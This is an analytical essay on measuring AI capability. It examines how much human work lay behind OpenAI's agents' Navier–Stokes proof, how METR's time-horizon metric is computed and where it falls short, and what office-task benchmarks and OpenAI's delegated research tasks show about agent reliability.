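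Much of that human work also went into the agents' solution. Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a singularity by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a force that was not smooth, and the prize requires a smooth one. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work. Dividing 90 years by 88 hours counts the time spent on that work as time the AI saved, even though the AI used the work. The co-scientist's hypothesis about phage tails also built on earlier human research.

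A better comparison is with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had spent almost a year on closely related problems. By late August they had a checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI's agents solved a version without a force in about 50 hours, using roughly 5,000 agent-hours. Two people working full-time for a year would work about 4,000 hours. In elapsed time, the agents were up to 175 times faster, but they used at least as many working hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge also made extensive use of Claude and OpenAI's models, so this isn't a comparison with unaided people.

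OpenAI started its run after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, which wrongly suggested that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Believing that a problem can be solved helps a company decide where to spend several million dollars. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its software. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If the data did help, some of the pair's year of work should be counted as part of the AI's time.

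OpenAI's staff contributed too. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, told the agents about the Euler result, and used Codex, the company's programming agent, to pass the best ideas between groups. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the staff spent on this. The 88 hours also leave out the model's training, which began on August 28 and was still going on during the run.

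The proof is still strong evidence of the agents' ability. The specialists had the same papers and had not managed the last step, and the agents did it in under four days. But no speed ratio can be calculated, because there is no human result to compare it with.

The time-to-solution is 88 hours for a written proof and 105 hours for a software-checked one. It is longer if the proof must also be one that mathematicians can learn from. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026), published more than two weeks after the agents finished, quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

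## METR's time horizon: human working time as a measure of difficulty

Nobody knows how many hours people would have needed for the Navier–Stokes proof, so we can't calculate a speed ratio for it. METR's time horizon uses human time to measure a task's difficulty instead of an AI system's speed. METR times people on a task, then checks whether an AI system can do it at all. Similarly, a hiking guide that calls a trail a six-hour walk gives a cyclist some idea of how demanding the route is, even if the cyclist finishes in two hours.

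A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR doesn't divide this time by the model's own running time, so a four-hour horizon doesn't measure how fast the model works.

### From timed attempts to a curve

Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

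Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. To time them, METR collected 563 attempts by 140 people. Its contractors were professionals with about five years' experience on average, and worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues used only some of the HCAST tasks, and 286 of the roughly 460 attempts on those tasks counted as successful.

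The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the result. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable human attempt.

Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

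p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, which means that the natural logarithm of its odds of success drops by 0.6 whenever the human time doubles. Dividing 0.6 by the natural logarithm of 2 gives a β of 0.866. The 80% horizon is then:

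240 × (1/4)^(1/0.866) ≈ 48 minutes

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

By the same formula, this model's 99% horizon is just over a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a post about the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because even a perfect model could not reach 99% if 2% of them were broken.

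### What the hours do not mean

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, says this does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours, as many people assume. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent that finishes a four-hour task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes two hours. Some terminology encourages the misreading. For example, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls the measure "autonomy time", although it defines the measure correctly.

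Time horizons are also measured in working hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, so a one-month horizon is 167 hours, not the 720 hours in a 30-day month.

Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them. A long task in METR's sense might be debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Kosmos's 1,500 papers would therefore not count as a 375-hour reading task, although Edison added up their reading times in its tally.

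A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, and the model's chance of success can differ from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again gains nothing on the tasks it always fails. This is the extreme case in which repeated attempts would have been useless in the GDPval calculation, and it applies to a large share of METR's tasks.

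### Outsiders, bonuses and failed attempts

Like the RE-Bench experts, METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on. They took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and the models of the time failed all of about 30 attempts at it. Overall, the models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than would be expected from the maintainers' times.

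If the 5-to-18-fold range held generally, a 12-hour horizon would cover work that takes a maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The range is rough because only four of the problems had both times. But a manager who reads "12 hours" as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work is probably considerably overestimating what the model can do.

METR's pay scheme also affected the times. Contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so someone who was stuck could often earn more by giving up and starting another task. METR leaves failed attempts out of the human time, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption. But some failures do show that a task is hard. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR still counts it as a three-hour task.

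Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter and models look less capable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted the failed attempts and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. The omission matters most for long tasks, where often more than half of the human attempts failed.

Kwa and colleagues used the same method to calculate a time horizon for people and got about 1.5 hours, even though contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task. They consider the figure artificially low because people had a reason to quit. It would therefore be misleading to say, on this evidence, that a model with a two-hour horizon had overtaken human professionals.

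The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how a weak human baseline can inflate a model's time horizon. It calculates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's contractors. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was over 800,000 years, because the model's success rate fell so slowly with task length that its curve barely met the contractors' curve. In the discussion of the post, a calculation that assumed better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks reduced the horizon to 35.9 minutes. METR's usual horizon is much less sensitive to the human baseline's success rate, because it depends only on where the model's success rate reaches 50%. But testing whether a model beats people at long tasks requires a baseline from people who were trying to finish them.

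### Too few long tasks

When METR (2026) released an enlarged set called Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it published these estimates:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

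In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

The ranges are wide because few tasks are long enough to test the newer models. Of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set, 31 take eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. *how to game the metr plot* pointed out a similar shortage in the original data, which had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar problems, perhaps without intending to.

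In another analysis, from March, METR (2026) measured how unreliable the human times are. About 80% of individual attempt times were within a factor of three of the best estimate of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours might take only four.

Such errors tend to inflate a model's horizon, because the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many whose times are too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR stressed that the correction is very uncertain. The correction for failed attempts is about as large but raises the horizon.

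A few tasks can also change a model's horizon substantially. Without the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because those tasks include RE-Bench, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores genuine.

Doing better on easy tasks can also lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

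METR estimates Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary greatly in difficulty. That looks too pessimistic for Opus 4.6, because METR also got an 80% horizon of a little over an hour with a method that follows the observed success rates without assuming a particular curve. Those success rates come from easy and hard tasks together, so they already reflect the variation in difficulty.

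### Beyond 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, so if a model completes most of them, its results don't show the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. A "20-hour" horizon from these tasks mostly means that they are too short to measure the model.

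METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

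The human times for the added tasks are estimates, so the measure relies less on timed work as models improve. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times from AI models' results, since timing people for every new test is slow and expensive. This could be useful for rating large numbers of tasks. But because the predictions are based on AI results, they are a poor way to check whether tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI.

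The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With the enlarged set, METR got 131 days for models released since 2023. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 129 days, using METR's data. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. At 131 days per doubling, models would reach any given horizon 131 days later than METR's chart suggests. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version.

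An error that grows with task length is more serious, because if METR overestimates how long people take on long tasks but not short ones, progress looks faster than it is. METR has timed too few long tasks to rule this out. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible error in the opposite direction. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, whose fast times would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow.

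A tenfold increase in human time can also add much more difficulty for an AI at one point on the scale than at another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed the relationship between human time and AI difficulty to curve instead of assuming a straight line. It was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may be partly because, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which takes an AI very little effort.

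### Office software instead of code

METR's tasks are less messy than most work. Each has a clear goal and an automatic score, and none requires working with other people. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 complicating features, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone, each of the longer tasks had. The tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered the models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. Models improved at similar rates on the more and less messy tasks, but even the messiest task had only eight of the features.

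Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its graphical interface, partly because models were bad at seeing what was on the screen. METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests computer use on 108 realistic jobs. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, emails, a bank's website and an old report, and a new email changes the facts halfway through. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent tested, completed 20.6% of the jobs. For METR's software tasks that take people about 1.6 hours, the fitted curve for the older Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 77%.

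Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which requires an agent to get every part of a job right. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% when partly finished work counted. Human time is also a weaker guide to difficulty here. Agents often failed jobs that people found easy, typically because they forgot a stated condition, missed a new message or guessed when they should have asked the user. The time a person takes is a poor predictor of whether a job invites such mistakes. Length still matters, since agents completed almost none of the longest jobs.

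The previous version of the test allows a rough estimate of the horizon. Its median task takes people two minutes, and Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of a checked version of it. A curve of METR's type through these two results crosses 50% at about 17 minutes:

| | Median human time | Opus 4.8's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 2 minutes | 83.5% |
| Point where the curve crosses 50% | about 17 minutes | 50% |
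| OSWorld 2.0 | 96 minutes | 20.6% |

Two tests with different rules are a weak basis for a curve. Even so, 17 minutes is about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on software, in line with METR's earlier comparison. A horizon should therefore be reported with the kind of work it measures.

### Whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on

Some researchers have tried to use the curve to learn how agents fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work in a task. Its success rate would then have a half-life. An agent with a four-hour horizon would complete 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. METR's curve falls more slowly, to 35% and 23% in the earlier example. Later analyses found that the slower decline fits better, and Ord concluded that an agent's failure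 rate drops as it gets further into a task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion. The same decline can appear when failure rates are constant but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are hard:

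| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |

The apparent failure rate falls from 40% to 16% because the longer successes are more likely to come from the easy half, although the agent never becomes more reliable during any task. Running each task several times helps separate these explanations by showing whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. But Zhao points out that this still requires assuming that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

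Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models, using artificial tasks whose steps software could check. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in the shorter and longer tasks. The longer task's prompt also contained longer lists, which accounted for the largest part of the drop in accuracy.

These were small artificial tasks, and the size of the effect may not carry over to software projects. The result is still a good reason not to treat a horizon as the time an agent can work before it fails. Nobody can work out from an agent's four-hour horizon how likely the agent is to be on track halfway through an eight-hour task. A company that splits an eight-hour job into two four-hour jobs may also get better or worse results than the curve suggests.

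### OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks

OpenAI has used the same kind of scale for its own research. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published that November. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

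A success rate of 46% at about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, which seems low given that METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models. The difference between insiders and outsiders could explain much of the low figure. If OpenAI's two to four hours is how long its own researchers would need, an outsider might take 5 to 18 times as long, or between 10 and 72 hours. OpenAI's tasks are also real work and lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks.

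The rise from 23% to 46% fits METR's trend reasonably well. If the slope is 0.6 per doubling, the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling every four months. If the curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's, the doubling time is a little under three months. However, researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may have handed over harder tasks as their trust grew, which would hide some of the improvement, or learned which tasks to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it.

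The average also depends on the mix of tasks. If monitoring and serving code were the only two kinds, monitoring would have to make up 39% of the tasks to give an average of 46%. Raising its share to 50% would lift the average to 52%, even if the agents performed no better on either kind.

The 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that somebody chose to delegate, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. It also isn't a speed ratio, because the two to four hours refer to the size of the task, and a success rate leaves out both the agents' running time and the researchers' review time. At that success rate, GDPval's formula implies that a researcher who delegates three-hour tasks and redoes every failure saves working time only if instructing the agent and checking its output take less than 83 minutes per task on average.
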